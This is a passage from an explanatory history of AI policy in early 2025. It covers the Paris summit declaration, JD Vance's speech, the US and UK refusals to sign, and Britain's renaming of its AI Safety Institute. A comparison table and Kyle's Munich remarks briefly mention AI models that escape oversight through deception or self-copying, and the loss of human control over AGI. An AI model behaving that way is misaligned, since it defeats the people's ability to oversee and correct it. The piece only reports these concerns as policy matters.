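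### What the Paris declaration contains

EU governments had endorsed the declaration by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Vance spoke in Paris on the 11th, so his speech did not cause the omissions in the text. The Trump administration had been in office since 20 January, so American officials might have pressed for changes to earlier drafts. If the drafters made concessions, they gained little, since neither the United States nor Britain signed.

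The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is about two pages long. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including China and India, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories twice ask for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", each time at the end of a longer list of qualities such as "inclusive" and "ethical". They also say AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They "commend" the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but only "note" the voluntary commitments made there, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them.

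The word "risks" appears once in the statement, where the signatories promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation. They don't mention weapons, cyber-attacks, catastrophic harm or systems that escape control, a clear difference from the earlier texts.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
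|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help for non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Models that escape oversight through deception or by copying themselves | Not mentioned |
| Next steps on safety | Tests and a shared scientific understanding of the risks | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk, ready for the French summit | Further work on information integrity and transparency |

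The declaration broke most clearly with Seoul by setting neither a threshold for severe risk nor a new date for agreeing on one, so a government could sign it without accepting that any AI system was too dangerous to release.

The signatories of the declaration also addressed other harms, though without calling them risks. They wanted to avoid market concentration, narrow inequalities between countries, prepare workers for change and limit energy use. They attached practical measures to several of these aims, including the public interest AI platform and the observatories, but none of these measures dealt with the severe risks that had brought governments to Bletchley.

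### Critics, defenders and the French motive

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit "a missed opportunity" and wanted governments to discuss both misuse by non-state groups and the dangers of autonomous systems. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, criticised the summit for having "pivoted to boosterism". Transformer claimed that Paris had ignored the promises made at Seoul "entirely". That is too strong, because several companies had published the frameworks they had promised in time, but it is nearly true of the governments.

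Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp wrote about the summit as directors of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they also asked whether the summit was a missed opportunity, though they credited it with making the sustainability of AI a subject of international politics.

Others were glad that the focus on extreme risks had ended. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, published by Tech Policy Press, called fears of losing control of AI "far-fetched" and claimed that governments had adopted the term "AI safety" partly to "mollify the AI doomers". An analysis republished by eTrade for all, a development partnership, called the summit a success for shifting attention to innovation and the public good.

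Critics and defenders disagreed mainly about whether governments should prepare for a danger before there is firm evidence of it. The organisers wanted to work from established science, and Bouverot promised in the press kit a shift "from science fiction to reality". French critics had already objected to this attitude when the commission published its report. *Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report* accused its members of mocking warnings about existential risk without scientific justification, leaving out the whole field of AI safety research, and failing to apply the precautionary principle to potential catastrophes. Under that principle, lack of proof is a poor reason to wait if the harm would be irreversible. The organisers could reply that governments have limited time and that AI was already causing problems with jobs, energy and disinformation, but this would justify broadening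 the agenda, not leaving a sentence about loss of control out of a two-page declaration.

Bouverot's July interview, the November note, the press kit and the declaration do not mention effective altruism or "doomers". The commission did write dismissively of "horror scenarios", and in December 2024 the French parliament's science and technology office (OPECST) complained in *ChatGPT, and after?* of both "irrational anxieties" and "excessive expectations". But neither body connected fears about AI with a movement or its donors.

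The summit programme kept discrimination and disinformation but almost entirely dropped loss of control. Disbelief in that risk and a stigma attached to EA would both predict this pattern, but disbelief has better support, because Bouverot openly said that she saw no evidence for the risk. She also disliked the word "safety", but her complaint was that it sounded discouraging, not that the field was disreputable. The censorship explanation fits France worst, because the only risk that the signatories named was to information integrity, the subject that led American conservatives to distrust "safety".

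Competition between states best explains France's change of course, which did not follow a change of president. France was not copying Washington, since Bouverot chose the summit's name and themes while Biden was still president, and Pouget thought the French approach was meant at least partly to oppose the American and British focus on security. Macron wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China, with open models and companies of its own. By February 2025 the American government had also turned against "safety", and both governments now wanted lighter regulation. France hoped this would help Europe catch up with the United States, while Vance wanted to keep the American lead.

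## What Vance said in Paris, and why Washington and London did not sign

On 11 February 2025, the summit's second day, JD Vance told the leaders in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", which he said was the title of "the conference a couple of years ago". *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) describes the speech as his first major policy address as vice-president. News emerged later that day that neither the United States nor Britain had signed the summit's declaration. News reports covered the speech and the two refusals together, which made them look like one decision. But Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech, and the British government's stated reason for refusing had little in common with his arguments.

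### The speech

According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes and organised the speech around four promises. The first was that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the preferred partner of other countries. He wanted companies to build the most powerful systems in America, with American chips. He said the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, and he expected over half of it to go to the United States.

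His second promise was light regulation, because he said too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He cited two EU laws that have little to do with extreme risks: the Digital Services Act, which sets rules for how online platforms handle content, and the GDPR, a privacy law that he said was so costly for small firms that some blocked European users. He did not name the EU's AI Act, which regulates powerful AI models.

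The third promise was that American AI would stay free of "ideological bias" and would not become a tool of censorship. Vance accepted that governments should stop predators from reaching children online, but he objected to governments stopping adults from reading opinions that officials consider misinformation. His example of bias was image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He blamed "governments, businesses and nonprofit organizations" for promoting social agendas through AI.

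Finally, he promised that AI would help American workers and "never replace human beings". He said AI executives "miss the point" when they talk about replacing workers.

Vance also warned the leaders that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation very often have "an incumbent advantage in the market", and said that governments should ask whom a proposed rule would benefit. Ted Cruz had used the same argument against the American institute in 2024, but Vance did not mention the institute.

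Vance's other warning was about "authoritarian regimes" that steal AI technology and use it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep adversaries from "attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He told the audience not to buy cheap, subsidised technology, such as CCTV and 5G equipment, from these regimes. He did not name any country, but reporters had no doubt that he meant China.

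Vance came closest to describing AI as dangerous at the end of his speech, when he told a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said weapons like it are "dangerous in the wrong hands" and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". The comparison makes the danger of AI depend on who has it. That covers theft, espionage and misuse by an enemy, but not loss of control, which could do harm whoever owned the system.

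### Five uses of the word "safety"

Vance used the word "safety" five times, with several meanings.

| Passage | What "safety" refers to |
|---|---|
| "AI safety" as the title of an earlier conference | The Bletchley summit and its agenda |
| "Hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future | Caution in general, in contrast to building power plants and chip factories |
| A "massive incumbent" asks governments for "safety regulations" | Regulation |
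| Governments should ask whom "that safety regulation" benefits | Regulation |
| Not "all concerns about safety go out the window" | Worries about AI, of no specified kind |

Only Vance's first use of "safety" points towards extreme risks, and only because they were the main subject at Bletchley. None of his uses refers to bias or misinformation. He attacked government efforts against both at length, but without calling them "safety", whereas Cruz had treated the word as a term for censorship. In Paris, Vance mostly used it to mean caution and the rules that result from it.

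The line about "hand-wringing" became the most famous of the speech, and The Spectator's *Read* put it above its transcript. In context, the line is about energy. Vance had just complained that friendly countries were losing industry and driving reliable power off their grids when AI needed both electricity and semiconductors. He was arguing about priorities and did not say whether the worries were justified. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that he said governments should put growth before safety. He did not use those words, although his closing remark that "focus matters" comes close.

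### What Vance left out

Vance did not mention effective altruism, "doomers", existential risk, or chemical or biological weapons. His silence about effective altruism is weak evidence, because many of the heads of government in the room had probably never heard of the movement, so even a politician who despised it would have had little reason to bring it up. His silence about catastrophe is stronger evidence. Many of those governments had signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophe, so they would have understood him if he had ridiculed that fear or named it as the one part of "safety" worth keeping.

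Vance certainly knew about the fear of existential risk from AI. In 2024, when he was a senator for Ohio, GZERO Media reported his claim that technology companies talked about it as a lobbying tactic to get friendlier regulation. In Paris he repeated the accusation, but spoke more broadly of "safety regulations". He therefore gave "safety" a bad reputation by linking it to corporate self-interest. Taken alone, his remark about nonprofits could refer to groups funded by effective altruists, but his examples were about race and sex in AI-generated pictures, which were never that movement's main concern.

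In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew a more hopeful conclusion from what Vance left out. He thought Vance might accept very light safety rules that dealt only with the most extreme risks, as long as large companies did not control the rules. He reached this conclusion by eliminating the other risks, and admitted that it required "reading between the lines a bit". Vance's promise to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries gives the idea some support. But Vance may have left out the most extreme risks because he thought they were exaggerated, and his 2024 comment makes that at least as likely.

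Supporters thought the speech was aimed at Europe, which fits the laws Vance chose to criticise. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of "European-style, risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation.

Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported that Vance had since told a Christian podcaster he was uneasy about some uses of AI and about treating it as a person. These moral and religious concerns have little connection to what governments discussed at Bletchley, and they don't show what he thought in February 2025.

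### Why the United States did not sign

Counts of the declaration's signatories differ slightly. The BBC gave 60 countries, while *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gave 61 "countries and regional blocs". The copy published by the Canadian prime minister lists 60 signatories, including the European Union and the African Union Commission. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported that Macron said countries could still sign in the hours after the summit, so some of the difference may come from when people counted.

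The American government declined to give its reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. What outsiders know comes from unnamed officials and from Vance's speech.

One reported objection was to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", both in the declaration's title. The refusal should not have surprised the French. Transformer's *Leaked*, which printed a draft dated 30 January, had already questioned whether the Trump administration would sign a text so concerned with diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. The organisers had almost two weeks to remove the language, but kept the title and the references to gender equality and linguistic diversity.

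The other objection was to international governance. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a Financial Times report, quoted an official from a signatory country who was at the talks. The official said the Americans had been put off by language about multilateralism, meaning cooperation among many countries through shared institutions. The signatories had made reinforcing international cooperation and coordinating governance a priority. CSIS reported both objections and added that the Americans disliked the references to environmental challenges.

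The objection to multilateralism has the better source because the official witnessed the negotiations, although one unnamed person from another government may not have known everything that mattered to Washington. The objection to "inclusive" and "sustainable" fits the speech better, since Vance attacked both "social agendas" in AI and energy policies that reduced the supply of reliable power. He was less hostile to governance, and asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would help AI to develop. Jeni Tennison, who runs the nonprofit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that the refusal was "unsurprising" from an administration that "blacklists these terms". A commentary in Worldcrunch argued that the objection to the vocabulary was a symptom of the Trump administration abandoning multilateral diplomacy altogether.

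The two objections are compatible, and neither depends on the practical effects of the declaration, which was non-binding. The Americans probably refused because signing would have endorsed ideas they rejected. A source close to the organisers told PYMNTS, a business news site, that they had expected the Americans to abstain because of US resistance to strict regulation, but the declaration contained none. Under Biden, the United States had endorsed inclusivity in a multilateral declaration at Seoul, so the change of government explains the refusal better than anything new in the French wording.

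The reported objections also had nothing to do with preventing AI catastrophes. Semafor's headline, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), is misleading because the declaration hardly dealt with safety. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that Washington was avoiding the word "safety" or the field.

### Why Britain did not sign

Britain did give reasons. Tom Wells, a spokesman for Keir Starmer, said the declaration did not provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" or do enough to address national security and the challenge AI poses to it, Adamson and Madhani reported. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from a member of the House of Lords, repeated these reasons in almost the same words in a letter on 24 July and restated the government's intention to legislate on AI.

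On security, Wells had a point, since the declaration did not cover weapons or cyber-attacks. Britain was asking for more about one group of severe risks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its officials were embarrassed by them. (He did not ask for anything about loss of control, at least not by name.)

British ministers also signed texts on cybersecurity and sustainability at the summit, so they evidently did not object to sustainability as the Americans reportedly did. But according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, Britain joined the United States in declining two further statements, one on workers' rights and sharing the gains from AI, and the other on limits on autonomous weapons and human oversight in war. Britain wanted to hear more about national security but turned down the statement on war, which proposed restricting armed forces rather than protecting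 a country against attack.

People close to the government described the problem differently. One told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". A government source told PYMNTS that Britain had been unable to amend specific language, and that the French approach differed from the one taken at the 2023 summit. These accounts suggest that Britain objected to something in the declaration, while the official reasons were about what it lacked. Both could be true, but nobody identified the passages involved. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

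Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. On Monday 10 February, after the American objections had become public, Peter Kyle told Politico that Britain was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force", City AM reported. On Tuesday, after the refusal, Starmer's spokesman claimed that officials "were not aware of the US reasons or position". Officials may not have known the American reasons, which Washington never published, but it is harder to believe that they did not know its position, since Kyle had been asked about the objections the day before. Downing Street insisted that "this isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

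Britain had reasons to want American goodwill that week. Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, "cautiously" welcomed Britain's refusal to sign, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. *The Paris AI Summit*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, attributed the decision both to alignment with the United States and to an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

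Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, expressed both motives before the summit began. He complained to Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete about technical research or government testing of AI systems, and said that if the Americans did not sign, Britain "should strongly consider" declining too.

The American refusal to sign probably gave Britain a reason to turn its own reservations into a refusal. The British government's complaint about security was accurate and may well have been sincere, but the government also said it agreed with much of the declaration, and governments often sign non-binding statements they consider inadequate. No named official has confirmed this explanation, and the order of events shows only that Britain could have followed the United States.

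Britain had led on AI safety, and Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact told the BBC that refusing to sign risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. Downing Street still used the word "safety". Asked whether the government was worried about upsetting France, its spokesman said that the government wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset" and was "continuing to support the work of our AI Safety Institute", according to a report republished by Storyfa. Three days later, Kyle renamed the institute. When Twycross defended the refusal in July, she wrote twice about "AI security" and did not use the word "safety".

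## Why Britain renamed its institute

Peter Kyle said he renamed the AI Safety Institute to describe its existing work more accurately. Many journalists thought he was trying to please Donald Trump's administration. Both explanations could be true, because the only subjects Kyle ruled out were bias and freedom of speech. American conservatives had complained about government work on those subjects, and the institute had always given them less attention than weapons and hacking.

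### From the first report to the letter of 24 February

Axios first reported on Thursday 13 February, citing unnamed sources, that Britain would replace "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. Kyle sent Axios a statement ahead of the official announcement, calling AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress" and promising to focus on its most serious risks. Late that evening, before Kyle had explained the decision in public, Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presented the renaming as part of a British effort "to better align with the US".

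The next day, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle explained the new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. He said it matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". He described the institute's staff as scientists who studied how AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and how it "could undermine human control". He said they were "not looking into freedom of speech" and "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". In the government's press release, he called the changes "the logical next step" and promised that the institute's work "won't change".

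In a television interview that Brooksl reported for ITN, Kyle presented the new name as a way to tell people about work the institute was already doing. "I want to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing," he said. In his six or seven months as technology secretary, he had seen its staff examine what new models could do with chemical, biological and radiological threats. They worked with the companies, on a voluntary basis, to reduce those dangers before release.

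On 24 February Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, saying the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations". In a written statement to both Houses of Parliament that day, titled "AI Security Institute", he said the new name better reflected the staff's "essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed on".

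| Text | Reason for the new name | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | A focus on "serious AI risks with security implications" | Not mentioned |
| Munich speech, 14 February | "What most people would expect" | "Would be catastrophic" |
| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | "Public expectations" | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
| Written statement, 24 February | Priorities the staff "have always focussed on" | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |

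### Loss of control stayed in the remit

Several early reports got the most important part of the change wrong by suggesting that the institute had given up work on AI systems escaping human control. In Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the institute's staff would now work on countering "AI cyber threats". Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* claimed that the new focus would cover only harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as fraud and biological weapons, which would exclude an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

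The press release probably caused the mistake. Its examples of serious risks were weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it contained nothing about loss of control. Meyer published his article before Kyle spoke.

In Munich, Kyle said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". AGI means AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Kyle's language was stronger than that of ministers in 2023, who had stressed how unlikely the danger was. He also cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He included the same warning in his letter and his written statement.

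The committee did not publish the letter until 12 March (UK Parliament, *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). But the delay does little to excuse later reports that repeated the mistake, since anyone could read the warning in the speech from 14 February.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said "It's not just bad actors that might use AI to threaten our security" in a comment that Transformer published on the day of the announcement. He added that the institute still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems". Eight months later Baroness Lloyd, a minister, still listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects when she answered a question in the House of Lords.

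Kyle left loss of control out of the press release, which most journalists would read, but gave it some of the most emphatic lines of his speech. The speech is the best evidence against the idea that he was trying to escape a reputation for doom. If the stigma of effective altruism had driven the decision, ministers should have dropped loss of control first, or at least stopped mentioning it. Perhaps his press officers thought voters would find fraud and child abuse easier to understand than a machine that resists control. The omission may show some embarrassment about the subject, but the speech makes a deliberate retreat from it very unlikely.

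### What the institute dropped and what it added

When Rishi Sunak founded the institute, he promised that it would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute had invited researchers to apply for grants to study how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when transport and emergency services use it, Meyer reported. In February 2024, the technology trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the institute would choose which models to test based on their estimated risk in relation to "national security and societal impacts".

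In February 2025 the institute rewrote parts of its website. Politico compared the versions, and Transformer reprinted its findings:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "Societal impacts" as a reason to evaluate models | "Societal resilience" |
| "Public accountability" as a reason to evaluate models | Keeping the "public safe and secure" |
| References to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" | Removed |

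According to Tech Brew (2025), Politico thought the new language matched themes in JD Vance's Paris speech. Removing "unequal outcomes" fits his attack on social agendas in AI. Removing "public accountability" fits less obviously, because Vance himself wanted governments to be suspicious of large AI companies, but this edit may matter more than the others. Testing for accountability means publishing results so that outsiders can judge the companies, whereas a government can keep the public "safe and secure" while telling it very little. Kyle said in Munich that Britain would share its results from testing foreign models with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

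AISI continued some research on society after the edits. A version of its website with the new vocabulary lists work on "foundational safety and societal resilience", along with tests of autonomous capabilities. AISI therefore still used the word "safety" to describe its research after the government had removed it from the institute's name.

Kyle also ruled out "freedom of speech", but he did not say whether the institute would stop studying disinformation and manipulation, which ministers had written about in 2023. People who considered such work a threat to free expression used the same language. ITIF (2025), a think tank that generally favours technology companies and light regulation, assumed that the institute would stop studying disinformation. But in the press release Kyle also promised to protect citizens from people who use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way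 of life", which could easily include a foreign disinformation campaign.

Kyle added more to the institute's work than he removed. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. Kyle told the audience in Munich about attackers who had stolen $25 million by impersonating bank officials with live deepfakes on a video call. He also cited a charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, which had seen reports of AI-generated abuse images quadruple in a year. The government had already announced plans to outlaw owning AI tools optimised to produce such images.

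The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, to measure what frontier models can do in sciences that have both civilian and military uses. Kyle ordered the institute's staff to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He had mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek at the start of his speech, and told ITN that Britain was "now starting to test models from around the world".

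Some of this work was new, but the institute had studied weapons and hacking from the start. Fraud and child abuse images were further from its founding purpose, since ministers had set it up to study the most capable models, and criminals often use cheap or openly available ones. "Security" now covered risks ranging from forged video calls to the loss of human control over AI. It was nearly as broad as "safety" had been, and the main difference was that it excluded bias.

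### The objections and the government's reply

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and told The Independent that ignoring such risks could turn the public against the technology. This warning challenged Kyle's claim to be following public expectations. Birtwistle also said it was "unclear if there's still a plan" to deal with the harms the institute would no longer work on.

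Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried about the data companies use to train their models. He argued that if the government took no interest, the largest internet platforms would decide such questions by themselves.

A spokesperson for Kyle's department replied that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). This is too strong, because Sunak named bias as part of the institute's purpose, and its staff used societal impacts to decide which models to test. But if the spokesperson meant that bias always came behind weapons and hacking, many people would agree. ITIF wanted faster adoption of AI and had little in common with the Ada Lovelace Institute, but both thought that the AI Safety Institute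 had always worked mainly on extreme risks. ITIF concluded that the rebranding "achieves little".

Ministers said that the institute's work "won't change", but also announced that it would drop bias. These claims are hard to defend together, because dropping bias was worth announcing only if it changed the institute's work. The simplest way to reconcile them is that Kyle was giving up a minor programme and wanted people to notice.

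Kyle answered Birtwistle's question about a plan in his letter to Onwurah. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy. The government was therefore still working on bias, but these programmes did not replace the institute's team of specialists and its early access to the most advanced models. Kyle did not say that anyone else would use such access to look for bias before a model came out.

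Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was less concerned with what the British institute had dropped than with its new partners. She thought the agreement with the defence laboratory showed that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, where such systems are vulnerable to hackers and may reveal sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate these dangers. But she warned that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead evaluators to declare AI systems safe before they were ready, and said evaluators must be "insulated from industry partnerships".

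Her account of the defence agreement went beyond what Kyle had announced. He described joint research on what models can do, not a plan to give them to the armed forces. The institute had also said since 2023 that it would not declare any system safe. But her point about independence was a good one. Kyle praised the institute's partnerships with AI companies as the root of its work, and the companies took part voluntarily. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to avoid offending that company, whatever the evaluator is called.

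### Why the change came in February

Kyle said the institute was renamed because the old name misdescribed its work, which is plausible. People who heard "safety" might have expected it to police offensive chatbots, but much of its effort went into measuring whether models could help someone make a weapon. Hogarth supported him in the press release, saying the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

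But this explanation doesn't account for the date. Labour had governed since July 2024 and the institute's priorities were public, so Kyle could have corrected a misleading name at any time in the seven months before he did. That November, the institute joined an international network of bodies with "safety" in their names. Kyle renamed it 25 days after Trump's inauguration. The delay doesn't prove that he had another motive, since a new minister needs time to learn his job and a security conference was a natural place to announce the change.

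"Public expectations" are an even less plausible cause. Kyle cited no poll, consultation or complaint from the public in the speech, the letter or the written statement. He may have been right about what people expected, but most had probably never heard of the institute.

The loudest complaints about "safety" had come from Washington, and Kyle's denials fit them closely. He said that the institute's staff did not judge speech or bias and that their tests were "not a barrier to market access" or a "blocker to innovation". He also praised American companies for having "shown the lead in taking security risks seriously". There is no evidence that Kyle had read Ted Cruz's letter to the attorney general, but his remarks could have been a reply to it and would have reassured American conservatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had already sponsored a bill for a centre without "safety"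 in its name, as Axios noted when it reported the British plan.

Vance's speech in Paris probably did not prompt the renaming by itself. Kyle announced the new name three days later, along with a joint team with the Home Office, a defence partnership and an agreement with an AI company. Officials could hardly have arranged all that in three days. If American politics influenced the decision, Trump's election in November 2024 is the more likely cause, since it gave ministers three months to prepare.

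Nobody involved seems to have said publicly when ministers first discussed the new name. Geoffrey Irving, who joined the institute as a research director and became its chief scientist, wrote about his time there in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) without mentioning the change. He described continuing research on loss of control and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. He also recalled that the range of useful things the institute could do "seemed to have contracted" for a time before it "expanded enormously", but gave no dates or reasons. His silence about the new name suggests that it did little to disrupt the research he cared about, but it isn't evidence of what ministers were thinking.

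### The delayed AI bill

The strongest evidence that Washington influenced British policy comes from a planned AI bill rather than the institute's renaming. Labour had planned a short bill that would require companies to submit their most powerful models to the institute for testing, which they were already doing voluntarily.

For several months Kyle appeared committed to the AI bill. In November 2024 he said he would legislate within a year (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). In December he gave MPs the impression that the bill was well advanced. On the weekend before the Paris summit, according to Transformer, he told The Times that the voluntary agreements would become mandatory and that he was confident Trump would not object.

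On 24 February, the day Kyle wrote to Onwurah, The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that ministers had postponed the bill to align with the Trump administration. They had intended to publish it before Christmas, but three Labour sources said it would not reach Parliament before the summer. One of them, a senior figure, described it as "properly in the background". Another said that a version had existed for months but its future was now uncertain because of Trump, and that ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, had told MPs earlier that month that "there is no bill at the moment".

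The sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted the bill and resented the delay. But their accounts match Vallance's public remark, and a government spokesperson did not deny the reported motive, saying only that ministers remained committed to legislation and would hold a public consultation. Onwurah asked Vallance whether the absence of a bill was a response to criticism of Europe by Vance and Elon Musk. The department told The Guardian in March that it was refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment". In July, when an MP asked about giving the institute legal powers, Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use".

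Britain's own priorities offer another, partial explanation. Coulter (2025), in *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand*, wrote that since taking power Labour had stepped away from calls to regulate AI and concentrated on using it to improve public services. In January 2025, two months after the cabinet agreed its commitment to AI, the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Jackson noted put innovation first and made little mention of safety. A government that badly wanted growth might have reconsidered the bill whoever was president. But Kyle was still defending the bill in February, so Coulter's account makes the retreat from regulation look earlier and smoother than it was.

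According to The Guardian, ministers had designed the bill to address fears that AI could become "a risk to humanity". Delaying it weakened the government's protection against extreme risks, even as the renaming committed the institute more firmly to studying them. A government trying to please Washington could reasonably do both, because American critics objected far more to binding rules on companies and official work on bias than to voluntary tests of AI for weapons risks. If ministers had stopped believing in extreme risks, they would have had no reason to keep the research.

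Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, gave both explanations on the day of the announcement. He thought the change was "mostly because of the US election" and told his readers to see it primarily as Britain "attempting to suck up to Trump", but he also called it "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks". He argued that governments in 2023 had been under great pressure to include bias and ethics in "AI safety", and that this gave Republicans who disliked that part a reason to reject the whole programme. In his view, Britain could protect the work on catastrophic risks from partisan disputes by separating it from bias and ethics and calling it "security". The Center for AI Policy also thought that "AI safety" had stretched to include partisan issues, and added that American policymakers increasingly treated technology as a form of national power.

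Hashim's account explains more of the evidence than that of Meyer, who thought Britain was "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Vance wrote on Twitter in the week of the Paris summit that the risks of AI were either "overstated" or "difficult to avoid". Kyle was willing to tell an international audience in Munich that losing control of AI would be a catastrophe that governments had to avoid "at all costs". The two men disagreed almost completely about how serious the danger was. Kyle had adapted to the Trump administration's dislike of bias work and regulation, but not to its view of the risks.

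### "Doomsayers" and the agreement with Anthropic

Kyle came closest to attacking "doomers" near the start of his speech, when he said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He was contradicting people who doubted that AI would bring the economic growth, better-paid jobs and more efficient state he went on to talk about, so the line is not good evidence that he wanted to distance the government from effective altruists. Later in the speech he gave a warning about AGI that many effective altruists would have been happy to write. He did not mention the movement or its donors in the speech, the letter or the written statement.

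The same day it renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. Few large AI companies had closer links to effective altruism. The new Sovereign AI unit would work with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. According to Meyer, officials would also study how people use AI at work through the company's Economic Index, which draws on anonymised conversations with its Claude models. The government disclosed no financial terms. It hoped to reach similar agreements with other companies.

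Dario Amodei promised in the press release that Anthropic would keep working with the institute on evaluating AI capabilities. Anthropic was therefore both helping the government adopt AI and submitting its models to the government's evaluators. Khlaaf's warning about industry partnerships applies here, although a different part of the department made the agreement and there is no sign that it affected any test.

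The agreement with Anthropic is useful but limited evidence about stigma. Ministers who were afraid of any association with effective altruism would hardly have chosen Anthropic for the day they dropped the word "safety". The movement's bad name did not put them off, though they may simply have cared more about the company's products than about its origins, which few British voters would have known about anyway. The stigma attached to censorship best fits Kyle's decision, and he probably responded to it because it mattered in Washington rather than because he shared it.

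## Why the United States renamed its institute

Howard Lutnick does not seem to have said why he took "safety" out of the American institute's name, though Peter Kyle explained the British change several times. On 29 May 2025, five days before Lutnick's announcement, the Trump administration was still planning to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Officials had therefore probably not decided long before that "safety" was unacceptable. But somebody removed the word in the last few days, and may have objected to it.

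### Jay Obernolte's bill

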